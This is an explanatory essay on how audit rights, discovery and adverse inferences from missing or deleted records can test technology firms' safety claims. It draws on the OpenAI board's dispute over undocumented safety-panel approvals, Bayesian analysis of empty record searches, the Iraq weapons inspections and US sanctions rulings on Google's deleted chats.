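# Audit Rights, Discovery and Adverse Inference from Missing Records in the Scrutiny of Technology Firms

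## Safety claims, internal records and the means of checking them

Audit rights, discovery and adverse inference are legal means of checking what a company claims about its own conduct. An audit right, which can come from a contract, a statute or a settlement, lets its holder examine a firm's records or systems, or question its staff. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court or regulator draws against a party because evidence it should have been able to produce is missing.

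Audit rights, discovery and adverse inference from missing records were all in use before they were applied to technology firms. They matter for AI developers because most of what these companies promise about safety happens inside the company, where a committee approves a model, an engineer runs a test, and an executive reports the result to the board. These internal rules, approvals, tests and reporting lines make up the company's safety governance. An outsider who wants to know whether they worked must either take the company's word or get access to its records.

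### The approvals Helen Toner asked to see

In 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a nonprofit board that oversaw its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, also ran a joint safety panel to review new models before release. According to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released the following March. Helen Toner, a board member who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the documentation and found that the panel had approved only one of the three.

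Hagey interviewed dozens of people for *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Altman, and published this part as a newspaper excerpt. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the count as three claimed and one found. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) adds that Toner asked for documentation. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people for a 2026 investigation in The New Yorker and heard something similar. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said people alleged that Altman had deceived board members and executives about a product's safety testing requirements. Few people were present, so the two investigations probably share sources, and the second is weaker corroboration than it might seem.

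Altman rejects the general charge of dishonesty. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Musk lost the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In 2024, after Toner criticised Altman in a podcast interview, OpenAI said it was "disappointed" that she kept revisiting the subject, Fortune (2024) reported. The company pointed to an independent review which had concluded that the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023 (he returned within days) was not over product safety or security. OpenAI's reply did not address whether the panel had approved the other two enhancements.

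The episode breaks into four steps: a claim, a request, a missing record and an inference.

Altman's claim was unusually easy to check because it specified a body, a decision and the number of features. Anyone with access could look for three approvals. If he had said only that OpenAI took safety seriously, Toner would have had nothing specific to ask for.

She was also entitled to make the request, because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and Delaware law lets directors examine corporate books and records for purposes related to their role. OpenAI could have ignored the same request from a journalist or a customer.

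Toner then found a record of only one approval, where there should have been three. That record suggests that the panel left some trace when it approved something.

People most easily go beyond the evidence when they draw inferences from missing records. Two missing approvals may show that the panel never approved the features. Concluding that Altman's statement was false takes a further step, and concluding that he knew it was false takes another, because executives sometimes misremember meetings or repeat colleagues' mistakes. Considering a long list of complaints, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #12* that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members were lying about what happened. The argument has some force for the whole list, but for the approvals alone it overlooks the possibility of an honest mistake. Toner herself testified to "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single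 cause", as quoted by Ortutay and O'Brien.

In another incident from around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not mention the test during a six-hour board meeting, and TBPN Digest recounts that an independent director learned of it in a hallway conversation afterwards. Nobody had claimed to the board that the test was approved, so no director had thought to ask for the paperwork. A right to request records is of little use when directors don't know there is anything to ask about. A standing duty to report such tests to the board would have worked better, provided that someone complied with it.

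### What record each kind of claim should leave

Toner was checking whether people had followed a rule. AI developers make other kinds of claims about safety governance, and each kind requires different evidence.

The simplest safety claim is that a rule exists, which a company can prove with the rule's text, its date, the resolution that adopted it and any later amendments. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reports that OpenAI published guidelines in December 2023 under which its board can hold back a model that management considers safe. Proof is stronger when an outside party holds a copy, because the company cannot then quietly rewrite the document. For example, California's attorney general has a copy of the memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that Fortune (2025) describes. Zico Kolter, who leads OpenAI's safety committee, said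 the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had, such as requesting that the company delay a release. Such documents can show that a committee has a power, but it may go years without using it.

If people followed the rule, there should be a record of each decision: which version of the model the panel considered, who took part, what they decided and on what conditions. Exemptions need records as well. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not have to go through the panel. Al-Sibai recounts in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that when Murati followed up with the lawyer, he said he had never said that. His denial was better evidence than a missing record would have been, because it left less room for an innocent explanation.

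If someone ran a test on a model, there should be computer-generated records of the model version, the questions put to it, its raw answers, the times and the computing bill. Engineers can delete these logs or fail to keep them, but fabricating a convincing set afterwards is much harder than fabricating the minutes of a meeting.

Checking whether the company reported the result honestly means comparing the result itself with the account that went to the board or the public. Omissions are difficult to detect because every figure in a report can be correct while the worst run is missing, so a checker needs the full list of tests as well as the ones the company chose to describe. Toner's broader complaint was that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so that it was "basically impossible" to know how well they were working, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's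 board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. In Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, she calls the chief executive the board's "main source of information about the company". A board in that position has little to compare his account with unless it can see the underlying records.

The last kind of claim is that a safeguard works, for example that a model will refuse to help someone build a weapon. Governance records alone cannot settle this, because a developer may hold every approval its rules require and still release a model that users can easily talk out of its refusals, while a model that skipped review may turn out harmless. Musk's lawyer questioned David Schizer, an expert witness, on the assumption that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped its review. Piedmont Exedra reported Schizer's answer that a board cannot accept a chief executive skipping a review and misreporting it,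 even if the model later proves safe. Somebody has to test the model to find out whether the safeguard works, and the tests are immature. In their live coverage, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) recorded Toner telling the same court that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry".

### The legal concepts

Suppose a customer sues an AI developer, alleging that it sold a feature its safety panel had never approved, although the company had said the panel had approved it.

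The customer would normally carry the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact, and so would lose if the evidence were insufficient. The standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. In most American civil cases, the fact must be more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence), while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. European standards vary. A German civil judge must be convinced that the fact is true, which on its face requires more than a bare probability. OpenAI's directors did not have to meet such a standard when they dismissed their chief executive in 2023, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. The customer would have to meet the applicable standard by proving a negative from files that the developer holds.

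Discovery exists largely to deal with that imbalance. Under the American federal rules, a party can demand documents that are relevant to the dispute and proportionate to its needs, send the other side written questions, and question witnesses under oath before trial in depositions. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" in a deposition when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth about the legal clearance for skipping review. Plaintiffs usually have to show first that their complaint states a plausible claim, and a court's confidentiality order covers much of what they obtain. Discovery is narrower in continental Europe, where a party generally has to identify a particular document, or a narrow class of documents, and ask the judge to order its production.

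Privilege lets a company withhold certain confidential communications, chiefly those made to obtain legal advice. Murati could ask OpenAI's lawyer what he had said about GPT-4 Turbo, but a plaintiff who asked for the same advice could expect an objection. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so the company would still have to answer whether the panel reviewed the model. American courts generally refuse to draw an adverse inference from a valid claim of attorney-client privilege. Privilege is narrower in the European Commission's competition investigations, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that it does not cover exchanges with in-house lawyers.

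If the developer produces no record of approval, the legal consequences depend on why the record is missing. A duty to preserve requires a party to keep existing records once it expects litigation or an investigation. If an employee then deletes the panel's minutes, that is spoliation, the destruction or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. But if the panel never wrote minutes, the developer has not breached the duty to preserve. Failing to write them is a breach only if the developer had a duty to document, which requires a company to create the record whether or not it expects a dispute. This difference favours firms that write little down.

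A court can base a finding on missing evidence, as it did in the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith did not produce the missing jewel at trial, so nobody could value it. The judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it and showed otherwise.

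That instruction combined two devices that modern law usually keeps separate. With an adverse inference, the judge or jury may hold a missing record against the party responsible, but ordinarily doesn't have to. With a rebuttable presumption, they must treat a fact as true until the other side rebuts it. A presumption that the panel never approved an undocumented feature would therefore help the customer far more than permission to argue that it didn't, though the presumption's strength would depend on the legal system. Under the default American federal rule for civil cases, the developer would only have to produce some evidence of approval, and the customer would then still have to persuade the court that the panel hadn't approved the feature.

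### Who can use each tool

The customer in this example reaches the developer's files by suing. Other people have other routes, each with its own price of entry.

| Who is asking | Tool | What they need first | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent in a lawsuit | Discovery | A claim that survives early dismissal | Privilege, relevance, cost |
| Shareholder | Inspection of corporate books and records | Shares and a proper purpose | Often stops at formal board papers |
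| Regulator | Compulsory demands for documents and answers | A statute that covers the firm and the subject | Staff, expertise, duties of confidentiality |
| Contracting party | Audit right in the contract | Bargaining power before signing | The scope the parties agreed |
| Auditor | Access under a contract, statute or settlement | An appointment | The terms of that appointment |

Unlike the others discussed here, auditors have no power of their own. Their access depends on someone else's contract or legal authority, which usually also determines who reads the findings. Outsiders faced the same limitation with the review that OpenAI cited against Toner, an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI said the firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, but the public received only a summary, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

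A regulator's agreement with a company can also give a person access to its internal discussions. According to Fortune, the California memorandum allows Kolter to attend all meetings of OpenAI's for-profit board and see the information the board receives about safety decisions. He can therefore notice when a discussion that should have taken place did not, which someone reading selected documents two years later may miss. However, he sits on the nonprofit's board, so he is an insider and cannot replace an independent auditor.

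The tools also differ in which claims they can check. Documents and testimony can show whether a rule existed, whether people followed it, whether a test took place and whether the report matched the result. Checking whether a safeguard works requires access to the model, or at least to enough raw test data to judge the conclusion. A regulator or an auditor can have that access if the governing statute or contract provides it. Litigants may also be able to get it, since the American federal rules allow a party to test or sample electronically stored information held by its opponent, but a developer would strongly resist letting an opponent's experts examine its model, citing security and trade secrets.

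## What a missing record does and does not prove

If a search of a developer's files finds no record that its safety panel approved a model, that is evidence against the claim that the panel approved it. The evidence is stronger the more likely the panel was to record an approval and the more likely the search was to find the record.

### The arithmetic of an empty search

Let d be the chance that the panel recorded an approval it gave, and r the chance that a search finds a record that exists. If the panel approved the model, the search finds a record with probability d·r and finds nothing with probability 1 − d·r. If the panel did not approve it and nobody forged a record, the search always finds nothing. An empty search is therefore 1/(1 − d·r) times as likely without an approval as with one. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, an empty search multiplies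 the odds that there was no approval by the same factor.

Suppose companies make 1,000 claims of approval and 800 are true, so before any search the odds are 4 to 1 that a claimed approval happened. Suppose also that searches find 90% of existing records (r = 0.9). Careful panels that record 95% of their approvals (d = 0.95) leave 760 records, and searchers find 684 of them. The other 116 real approvals now look the same as the 200 that never happened. An empty search therefore raises the chance of no approval from 20% to 63% (200 of 316), multiplying the odds of no approval by 6.9.

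If the panels record only 40% of their approvals (d = 0.4), they leave 320 records, of which searchers find 288. Searchers therefore find no record for 512 real approvals. The factor falls to 1.6, and the chance of no approval rises only to 28%. On logic alone, then, a company benefits from the doubt that its own bad records create.

A 63% chance of no approval would satisfy the "more likely than not" standard of an American civil court, but the figure depends heavily on the starting odds. If nine claims in ten had been true, the same empty search would have put that chance at 43%. Two people can agree on the factor of 6.9 and still reasonably disagree about what happened, because one of them trusted the company more to begin with.

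The quality of the search limits how much a missing record can prove. Even if a panel records every approval, when a search misses one record in ten, finding no record can multiply the odds that there was no approval by at most ten. With careful panels and a search that finds only half of the existing records, finding none raises the chance of no approval from 20% to just 32%. Litigants can estimate r by testing their search on a sample of files.

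Estimating d is harder. An investigator can take approvals that emails or witnesses confirm and count how many left a formal record. That gives an average, but d must apply to the approval in dispute, which may not be typical. For example, a panel that minutes every scheduled meeting may still approve something in a hurried phone call the night before a launch.

Several missing records are also weaker evidence than they look, because they may be missing for the same reason. Helen Toner's request to OpenAI turned up one approval out of three. Squaring the factor of 6.9 to account for the two gaps, which gives about 48, is right only if the two records would have gone missing independently. If the panel discussed both features at one meeting and nobody took minutes, the second gap adds almost no evidence.

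The calculation so far assumes that no records are forged. If f is the chance that someone produced a false record of approval when the panel gave none, and searchers find false records as readily as real ones, the factor for an empty search becomes (1 − f·r)/(1 − d·r). Finding a record multiplies the odds of a real approval by d/f, and r cancels because it affects both kinds of record equally. The table again uses starting odds of 4 to 1 and an r of 0.9.

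| Real approvals recorded (d) | Missing approvals forged (f) | Chance of no approval if the search finds nothing | Chance of approval if the search finds a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 95% | 10% | 61% | 97% |
| 40% | 0% | 28% | 100% |
| 40% | 10% | 26% | 94% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

A little forgery barely changes the meaning of an empty search, but it means a found record is no longer conclusive. In the last row, the search is worthless because neither result changes the chances. If f rose above d, an empty search would count slightly in the company's favour. This could happen at a firm whose staff seldom minute real approvals but reliably forge records of approvals that never happened. Raw test logs deserve more trust than minutes because they are harder to fake, which makes f lower.

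### Silence from someone who could speak

The formula treats a missing record as a filing accident. But companies also choose what to show, and a company under suspicion would want to show an approval. Economists have a theory of what an outsider should conclude when someone could prove good news but stays silent.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, concluded that the outsider should assume the worst about a firm that stays silent. Suppose each developer's model has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and a developer can prove its score at no cost but cannot lie about it. Customers pay according to the score they expect. If every developer kept quiet, customers would expect 50, so any developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then expect the remaining silent developers to average 25, so everyone above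 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish, and customers take silence to mean a score of zero.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye asked why managers withhold even information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One of his explanations was that investors cannot tell whether the manager has the information at all.

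Suppose in the same example that a quarter of developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Developers with scores above 33 now publish, and the rest stay silent. Half of the silent group never ran the test, and their models would average 50. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Customers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they expect 33 from anyone who is silent, and a developer with a score of 30 does better by staying silent. Silence still lowers the customers' estimate, but only from 50 to 33, rather than to zero as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

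The share of developers that ran the test plays the role of d in the formula. If a rule forced every developer to run the test and keep the result, none could plausibly lack a result to show, and the harsher reading of silence would apply again. (Not having run a safety test may itself reflect badly on a developer.) Disclosure costs also weaken the inference, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. A developer with an excellent result may withhold it because the details would help a competitor or someone trying to misuse the model.

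The reasoning so far assumes a perfectly rational outsider. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a laboratory game to test how people actually interpret silence. A sender knew a number and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed about each other.

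Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, much as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more credulous.

The result suggests that customers and board members may not be suspicious enough of silent companies, since few of them ever learn what a company was hiding. Suspicion was the right response in the game because every sender had a number to show. Outside the laboratory, a silent company may have nothing to show, so more suspicion isn't always justified.

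### Inference and punishment

A company has little reason to destroy an approval, but more reason to destroy a record of a failed test. When it has thrown such a record away, a court has two reasons to hold the loss against it. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, explained both in *Nation-wide Check Corporation, Inc. v. Forest Hills Distributors, Inc.* (1982).

Forest Hills, a chain of stores, sold money orders for a company named Nation-Wide and failed while owing it about $71,000. To be paid ahead of other creditors, Nation-Wide had to trace its money through several bank accounts into the fund of more than $600,000 collected by the assignees winding up Forest Hills' affairs. One assignee, a lawyer named Stephen Gordon, had known about the claim for months. Ten days after Nation-Wide sued, he wrote to a senior partner at his law firm about the cost of storing Forest Hills' records.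 On the partner's advice, he abandoned many of them, including all the cheques for 1974, to the landlord of the storage space. Nation-Wide could then document the full route of only one transfer, of $1,204.85. The trial court inferred that the lost records would have traced the rest, and the appeals court upheld the inference.

Breyer's first reason was evidential. Someone who knows that a document matters to a lawsuit and destroys it is more likely to have felt threatened by it than someone who knows the same and keeps it. By the same formula, if companies destroyed 60% of damaging records and 20% of harmless ones, destruction would triple the odds that a record was damaging. If routine clear-outs raised the share of harmless records destroyed to 50%, destruction would multiply those odds by only 1.2. Breyer accepted that the evidence in Gordon's case was "perhaps weak", but it was enough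 because Nation-Wide had already shown most of the money's likely path by other means, leaving only a small gap.

His second reason was that holding the loss against the party responsible deters others from doing the same and puts the risk of a wrong judgment on the person who created it. This reason does not depend on what the records probably contained. Breyer saw the same motive in the old case of the chimney sweep's jewel. The goldsmith showed by keeping the jewel that it was worth something, but hardly that it was as fine as the jury had to assume.

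In *Missing Evidence* (1991), the evidence scholar Dale Nance distinguished two conclusions that lawyers tend to confuse when a party hides evidence. The first is that the party knows its whole case is bad. This inference is weak, because people in the right are often afraid of losing, and some of them cheat to avoid it. The second is that the party believed this particular piece of evidence would hurt its case. This inference is narrower and much stronger, but it can still be wrong. The document may have been embarrassing for an unrelated reason, or the person who threw it out may never have thought about its value as evidence. Nance argued that carelessness supports no inference about what the destroyer feared, although the other side has still suffered an injury that may need a remedy.

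The first reason also justifies too small a penalty to deter destruction. Suppose a company is certain to lose $10 million if a record reaches court, loses nothing if it destroys the record unnoticed, and gets caught half the time. If the court catches it and only assumes the worst about the record, the company pays the $10 million it would have owed anyway, so destroying the record cuts its expected loss to $5 million. Destruction stops being worthwhile only when the total bill for getting caught reaches $20 million, and an inference about the record's contents can justify only the first $10 million. Nance made the same point without the numbers, and added that a court must respond even to a party that would have deserved to win, because the court needs the evidence to find out who deserves to win.

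Scholars disagree about how openly courts should admit that they are punishing. Nance thought that many so-called inferences were really penalties designed to make parties produce evidence, and that in those cases the judge should set the size of the penalty rather than leave it to a jury's guess about the missing document. Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, went further and argued for a radical cut in jury inferences. Judges could treat a disputed issue as settled, or order a payment, without asking jurors to police conduct before the trial. Chris Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, argued that trials are one of the ways law shapes everyday behaviour, and that it is a mistake to judge them only by how well they uncover the past. On that view, a rule that sometimes gets the past wrong may still be a good rule if it makes companies behave better beforehand.

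That is a respectable position for a court, but it can mislead others who read the judgment. Nance noted that third parties treat a verdict as a statement about what happened. Suppose a company wiped its files, and the court therefore presumes that a safety panel never approved a model. The company may well deserve to lose, but a regulator or customer who wants to know whether anyone reviewed the model has learned much less than the finding suggests.

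### Iraq's missing weapons

The most consequential modern test of this kind of inference was the UN inspection of Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared some of them and hid others, including 85 operational missiles and its entire stock of biological weapons. In March 1992 it told UNSCOM, the UN inspectors, that it had kept back some banned weapons and then secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991.

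The inspectors wanted proof that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but Iraq told the Security Council in a 1997 letter that the destruction had been "entirely unrecorded" because nobody had foreseen a need to prove it (UNSCOM's account, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008). The evidence Iraq did offer was often false. Iraq moved weapon fragments between destruction sites, and it produced a document to show that 15 special missile warheads had arrived at Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them there the next day. Aerial photographs taken on 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction.

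When Iraq was invaded in March 2003, it still could not show that it had destroyed all the weapons it had once possessed. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Hans Blix (2003), who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, gave the example of some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that an Iraqi document suggested were "unaccounted for". The phrase was easy to misunderstand. The Project on Defense Alternatives explained that inspectors used it for reasons that included inconsistencies in Iraqi records and accounts. The missing quantity was the difference between two estimates, so an error in either could create it. When Iraq began digging up bombs at an old disposal site, Blix pointed out that counting the ones destroyed there would not be enough, because inspectors would still have to establish how many Iraq had made.

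Blix had reason to expect better records. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, observed that Iraq had a "highly developed administrative system" and had recently named many people who took part in the destruction, including 83 on the chemical side alone. He reasoned that if such details survived, records of the quantities surely did too. In the formula, this amounts to estimating d from the state's general habits. But officials who are secretly destroying weapons to hide that they ever existed have good reason to write little down. If so, d may have been close to zero for that event, and the missing records would then prove very little.

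By mid-February UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and had found no banned chemical or biological weapons, apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. Large stockpiles should leave traces, so the failure to find them was evidence that they did not exist. This evidence was far from conclusive, because the inspectors could not look everywhere and Iraq had hidden weapons before. Still, anyone who treated the missing paperwork as evidence against Iraq should also have given weight to the inspection results.

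Blix said of the 1,000 tonnes, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but added that nobody could exclude the possibility. He also insisted that Iraq had to produce the evidence and that inspectors did not have to find it. He mentioned South Africa, which had won the world's confidence by cooperating fully with inspectors for two years as it dismantled its nuclear programme. Placing the burden of proof on Iraq was a decision about who should suffer from the uncertainty. It could justify further inspections or continued sanctions without a finding that the weapons existed. Blix noted that many intelligence agencies were nevertheless convinced that the weapons existed.

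They were wrong about the stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. Paul Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told a Senate committee in October 2004 that Iraq had also got rid of its biological stockpile after the Gulf War.

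Missing records only partly explain the mistake. The agencies also had other intelligence, some of it bad, and years of proven deception gave them reason to think from the start that Iraq was very likely hiding something. But the deception turned out to be poor evidence that Iraq still had weapons. Iraq had lied about how and when it destroyed weapons that it really had destroyed, much like Nance's litigant who cheats despite being in the right.

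Iraq also lacked the simple incentive to prove good news that Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq's leaders believed further revelations about the weapons programmes would make the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but that continued denial would also keep the sanctions in place. She adds that the leaders had pervasive trouble controlling the subordinates who had to carry out their policy. A full account of the destruction would have helped Iraq's case in 2003, but it would also have meant admitting wrongdoing in 1991. A company that skipped a review, fixed the problem later and kept quiet about both is in a similar position, because the record that would clear its current model would also expose the earlier breach.

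## When records are deleted: sanctions and adverse inference in court

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), the judge let the jury assume that the missing jewel was of the finest quality without asking what the goldsmith intended by keeping it. An American federal judge who wants to draw a similar conclusion from deleted emails, chats or test logs must first apply Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e). The current version of the rule took effect in December 2015 and applies only to electronically stored information, which includes almost every record at a technology firm.

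### The steps of Rule 37(e)

James Donato (2023), a federal judge in California, applied each step to Google's internal chats in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*. The plaintiffs, including Epic Games (which makes the video game Fortnite) and the attorneys general of 38 states, claimed that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of apps on Android phones. Google's system permanently deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless an employee had turned on a "history" setting, and Google left the deletion running after the lawsuits began.

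A judge first decides when the duty to preserve records began. The duty starts once a party can reasonably foresee litigation, which may be long before anyone sues. In the Play Store case, both sides accepted that it began in August 2020, when Epic filed its claim. In a separate case about Google's search engine, the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023) put the date at May 2019, when Google expected litigation and began claiming privilege over documents. An AI developer's duty to keep its safety panel's minutes might begin with a serious accident or a lawyer's letter, but the release of a model would not normally be enough to trigger it.

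The next question is whether the party took reasonable steps to keep the information. Google had sent about 360 people a legal hold, an instruction to keep relevant material. It told them not to discuss the case in chats, and to turn history on if a chat did touch on it. Donato found this inadequate because Google left each employee to judge what was relevant and never checked what they did. Jamie Rosenberg, a former vice president, kept history off throughout and did not know that a type of contract central to the case was relevant. Google automatically preserved the same people's emails and could have done the same with their chats. The manager responsible for retention knew of no study of what that would cost.

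The information must also be lost for good. If a backup or a recipient's inbox holds another copy, the other side can get it through further discovery and the rule does not apply. Google produced about 52,000 more chats in February 2023, but Donato found that nothing could restore the deleted ones. Apple and OpenAI also dispute whether any evidence was lost. Apple alleged in August 2026 that a former engineer had sent an OpenAI colleague instructions for destroying evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026). OpenAI and its co-defendants replied that Apple did not argue that either employee had deleted anything, and in October the judge declined to decide the point yet, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports.

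The judge next considers prejudice, meaning harm to the other side's case, and the rule lets the judge decide how to assess it. Prejudice is hard to prove because the injured party has never seen the missing messages, but surviving chats can help. The Justice Department quoted one in which an Android executive wrote that she discussed revenue-sharing agreements "all day" with history off, although she was under several legal holds.

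Finally, the judge asks whether the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information's use in the litigation. People seldom admit this, so judges infer it from conduct. Donato noted that Google treated email differently, chose not to check on employees, and had messages showing that employees thought about lawsuits when choosing their chat history setting. In one message, an employee suggested turning history off because chats about Google's products were "more likely to come up in court". Google had also assured the court in October 2020 that it was preserving the relevant evidence, without mentioning the chats, and later falsely said that it could not change the setting for individual employees. Donato concluded that Google had intended to subvert discovery.

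| What the judge finds | What the judge can do under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| No duty to preserve, reasonable steps, or a replacement for the data | Nothing |
| Irreplaceable loss through a lack of reasonable steps, and prejudice | Order no more than is needed to cure the harm, such as letting jurors hear evidence about the loss |
| The same kind of loss, and intent to deprive | Presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must presume it, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment |

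A permissive instruction allows jurors to presume that deleted records were unfavorable to the party that deleted them, while a mandatory instruction requires them to. If an AI developer deliberately deleted its safety panel's minutes, a customer's lawyer could argue under a permissive instruction that the minutes would have shown no approval, and the jury could disagree. Under a mandatory instruction, jurors would have to accept that the minutes were bad for the developer, but they would still have to decide how bad. They might believe a panel member who testified that she had voted for the release.

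A court that finds intent may impose the severe remedies but does not have to. The committee that drafted the rule advised that "the remedy should fit the wrong", and Donato followed that advice. He ordered Google to pay the legal costs of the dispute over the chats, refused to decide the whole case on the basis of the deletion, and left any further sanction for later.

### Why carelessness is no longer enough

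Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether careless deletion could justify an adverse inference. *Rule 37(e)* (Joseph, 2015) lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among those that had allowed the inference for negligence in at least some circumstances. The leading case was the Second Circuit's *Residential Funding* (2002). Rule 37(e)'s drafting committee rejected it by name in a passage that Logikcull, a discovery software vendor, reproduces.

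The committee's main reason was that a careless person loses helpful and harmful files alike, so the loss is no evidence that a file was damaging. An instruction to assume the worst could then hurt a company more than the file itself would have. The committee also worried about the cost of what Gross (2015) describes as over-preservation, in which companies that fear severe punishment for a mistake keep far more data than a lawsuit could need.

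The new rule largely matches Dale Nance's view that when a party carelessly loses a file, the judge can repair the harm to the opponent but cannot presume what the file contained. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), for example, a magistrate judge found that BrandTotal had lost data it should have kept and that the loss had prejudiced Meta. According to the law firm Sidley, he still refused an adverse inference because Meta had not shown intent.

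A party that can prove loss but not motive is therefore in a weak position. Allman (2020) notes that the change makes even a permissive instruction harder to get, and that some critics called it the "end of sanctions". The critics have a point about deterrence, because a company that would rather not have old messages can simply neglect to keep them, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the neglect was deliberate. The amendment also did not change the law on physical evidence. In some circuits, a company may therefore face an adverse inference for carelessly shredding its only printed copy of a safety report, but not for carelessly deleting a file.

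### The English test

English judges apply a looser test. In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), the Court of Appeal considered what a judge could infer when a doctor did not testify about how he would have treated a woman in labour. It held that a judge may count a witness's failure to testify against a party if the witness could be expected to have important evidence. The inference can strengthen the other side's evidence or weaken that party's own. But the other side must first produce some evidence on the point, however weak. A good reason for not testifying defeats the inference, and a partly convincing one can reduce its weight.

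The test does not require intent to deprive, and the strength of the inference can vary with the quality of the explanation. In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court warned against reducing adverse inference to technical rules and told tribunals to use common sense. English judges usually decide civil cases without a jury, so they have less need for a rule controlling what jurors are told.

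*Armory* still applies in England, within limits, when someone has destroyed documents. The Court of Appeal held in *Malhotra v Dhawan* (1997) that a judge who cannot decide whom to believe may resolve the doubt against the person who destroyed the evidence. But a judge who has reached a clear view from the remaining evidence does not have to abandon it.

### Google's chats in four courts

Google's deletions came up in several American lawsuits, so different judges considered much the same conduct.

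Donato settled on a permissive instruction during Epic's trial in late 2023. Edelman, in *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, quotes him calling it "a reasonable and proportionate remedy". The jury found for Epic that December, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. Nobody can say how much the instruction contributed, since the jurors gave no reasons and had also seen Google's contracts and payments to other companies. Epic's similar case against Apple, which it mostly lost in 2021 without such an instruction, is a weak comparison because a judge decided it and the facts differed.

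In the search case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) asked Judge Amit Mehta in Washington to presume that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google on the purpose and effect of its contracts, that Google's justifications were pretexts, and that it had intended to keep its monopoly. It also asked him to stop Google from arguing that a lack of evidence for something showed it had not happened. This last request was the most modest and perhaps the easiest to defend. If Google deleted the chats in which employees might have discussed a plan, the lack of such chats is no reason to think there was no plan. The request would have barred Google from arguing otherwise, without asking Mehta to guess what the chats contained.

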